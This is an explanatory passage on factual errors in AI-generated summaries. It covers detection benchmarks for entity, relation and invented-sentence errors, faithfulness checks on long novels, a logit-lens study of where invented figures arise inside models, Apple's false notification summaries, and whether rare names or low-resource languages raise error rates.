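A single rate doesn't show whether a model got a name wrong or invented an event. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, separate three types of error, but they measure how well models recognise each type, not how often models make it. They had GPT-4o insert one error into each of a set of human-written summaries of everyday conversations, and people then checked the results. Because the researchers chose how many errors of each type to insert, the proportions don't show how often each type occurs in ordinary summaries.

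An entity error replaces one name with another. A relation error keeps the names but changes the relation between them, or a detail such as a date or quantity. A sentence-level error adds a statement with no basis in the original. Each model received the correct and altered versions together and had to classify the error as one of these three types, so guessing would be right a third of the time. These are the percentages of correct answers for English summaries.

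| Model | Entity | Relation | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.1 | 79.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.6 | 77.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.9 | 75.1 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.2 | 74.4 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.8 | 58.4 | 45.1 |

The order of difficulty is the same for every model, and in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Abdaljalil and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have an advantage because it generated the errors.

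In this scheme, naming Bedene as the player Murray beat is an entity error, and writing "destabilize" for "thwart" is closer to a relation error. If the detectors behind the leaderboards have the same weakness, they will miss wrong verbs more often than wrong names, and their rates will understate the kind of error that See and colleagues attributed to rare words. They may not have it, because finding an error by reading the article is a different task from comparing two versions of a summary.

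### Does checking get harder as texts get longer?

*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can tell faithful summaries of novels from unfaithful ones. The source passages are about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens long and come from 29 Chinese novels and from chapters of English books. Some errors occurred naturally in summaries by language models, while others were inserted to cover eight types, including wrong numbers, reversed logic and invented events. Half of the test summaries contain errors by design, so the results again measure detection rather than how often models fabricate. The figures are balanced accuracies, where 0.5 is chance.

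| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 | 0.740 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.755 | 0.665 | 0.680 | 0.670 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.590 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.568 | 0.608 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 0.773 | 0.770 | 0.800 | 0.760 |

The downward trend with length that the paper describes does not hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse after 16,000 tokens and then levelled off, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash got slightly better. There were only 100 summaries at the longest length, so the true figure for Claude could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.76. Training made a bigger difference than length. At 100,000 tokens, it raised Qwen3-8B from chance level to 0.76, well above the untrained Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size.

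Many of the mistakes were false alarms. Models treated a missing minor detail as an error, or flagged a general statement that covered a series of specific actions in the story. Sometimes a model flagged a sentence and then offered a correction identical to it.

This gives another reason for caution about Vectara's finding that rates rise with length. The summarisers may make more errors on long texts, but the detector, HHEM, may also raise more false alarms. *LongNovel* did not test HHEM, so we don't know how much its accuracy changes with length.

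### Where an invented detail appears inside the model

Ryu and colleagues, whose example of a Turkish summary wrongly placed a Scottish Cup semi-final in the "Champions Cup", also tried to find where in a model such errors arise. A language model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's vector reaches the output layer. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the output layer to the vector after every layer to show which word the model would write if it stopped there.

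One study had three models summarise English articles in other languages, and tracked details in the summaries that appeared in neither the article nor the reference summary. The software that found these details recognises numbers, units, dates and times, so the results are better evidence about wrong figures than about wrong names.

In Qwen3.5-2B, the probability of the invented details began to rise around layer 20 and jumped at layer 23. The jump came at layer 29 in Qwen3.5-9B and at layer 35 in Tiny-Aya-Global, a multilingual model. In all three models, words in the target language and words from the reference summary became probable at about the same depth, so the errors did not come from a separate translation step after a correct summary. The Qwen models gave the invented details high probabilities, while Tiny-Aya-Global usually gave them less than 0.5.

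Details that were in the reference but missing from the summary scored close to zero at every layer. The correct detail may still have been a serious competitor to the wrong one, because the measure averages over the whole summary and a correct date might have been a strong candidate at only one position. The model may also have simply summarised something else.

The layer where a wrong figure becomes visible may not be the layer that caused it. Ryu and colleagues also changed the vectors entering layer 23 of Qwen3.5-2B, moving them a tenth of the way towards the average vectors from the model's English summaries. Another language model rated the new summaries out of 5 for consistency with the article. The rating rose from 3.05 to 3.25 in Korean and from 3.23 to 3.35 in Arabic, hardly changed in Greek and Bengali, and fell from 1.34 to 1.19 in Georgian. This is weak evidence that the errors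 depend on what happens at that depth, at least in languages the model knows fairly well.

### False news alerts on iPhones

Errors of this kind have reached the public through an Apple feature, introduced in late 2024, that condenses several notifications from an app into one short summary. In December, users received an alert under the BBC's name that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an American health insurance executive, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC complained. An earlier summary of *New York Times* alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", although the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. Apple suspended the feature for news and entertainment apps in January 2025.

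Apple did not publicly explain how these errors arose. The second looks like a compression error, in which the model dropped "warrant" from "arrest warrant" and reported an arrest. The cause of the first is less obvious. Both alerts named the right person but reported a false event. "Mangione" had been an uncommon name in the news until that month, so in that alert the model reproduced a fairly rare name and got the common words wrong.

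### Do rare names still fail more often?

Neither Vectara nor Tamber and colleagues report how often models get uncommon surnames, drug names or exact figures wrong, or compare these errors with errors on common words. *Halluverse-M3* and *LongNovel* include wrong names, but researchers chose how many to insert. A model with a low overall error rate could therefore still have a much higher rate for rare names, and a high overall rate could come entirely from errors on common words.

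Vectara's split between simple and complex texts comes closest to measuring the effect of rare words. Models fabricated more often on complex texts, which include technical manuals with many strings that a model has rarely or never seen, such as the pin label "BTMODE[15:11]" in Vectara's example. But such passages are also dense and full of conditions. A summariser could copy every label correctly and still say that a pin controls the wrong setting.

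Rarity has had measurable effects in some other tasks. Models still fail to copy under-trained tokens, and frequent associations can displace rarer ones in models trained to demonstrate this effect. However, a medical concept's frequency had almost no correlation with how often language models invented a code for it. None of these tests involved summaries, where a model must reproduce a name without being told that one is needed.

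Ryu and colleagues measured an effect of scarcity in summaries, but for whole languages rather than individual words. They grouped 24 target languages by how much text and other material exists for each. The table gives the average consistency rating, out of 5, when models summarised English articles directly in those languages.

| Model | Well-resourced languages | Middle group | Poorly resourced languages |
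|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 3.65 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 4.25 | 4.12 | 3.25 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.33 | 4.06 | 3.28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.57 | 4.32 | 4.08 |

All four models were less consistent in languages with less material. The drop was 2.4 points for the smaller Qwen model and 0.5 for the larger one, so scarcity seems to matter less as models improve. The language model that rated the summaries may be less reliable in languages such as Khmer and Georgian, which would distort the comparison. Writing a whole summary in an unfamiliar language is also much harder than copying one unfamiliar name into an English sentence.

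For names, the evidence from recent summaries is still anecdotal. "Champions Cup" may have replaced "Scottish Cup" because it was more familiar, but "Mangione" appeared correctly in a summary that was otherwise false. A fair test would use two versions of the same article, one giving the main character a common name and the other a rare name, and count how often summaries reproduced each name correctly. Ladhak and colleagues used almost this design in their experiment with nationalities, but they varied where a name came from, not how common it was.
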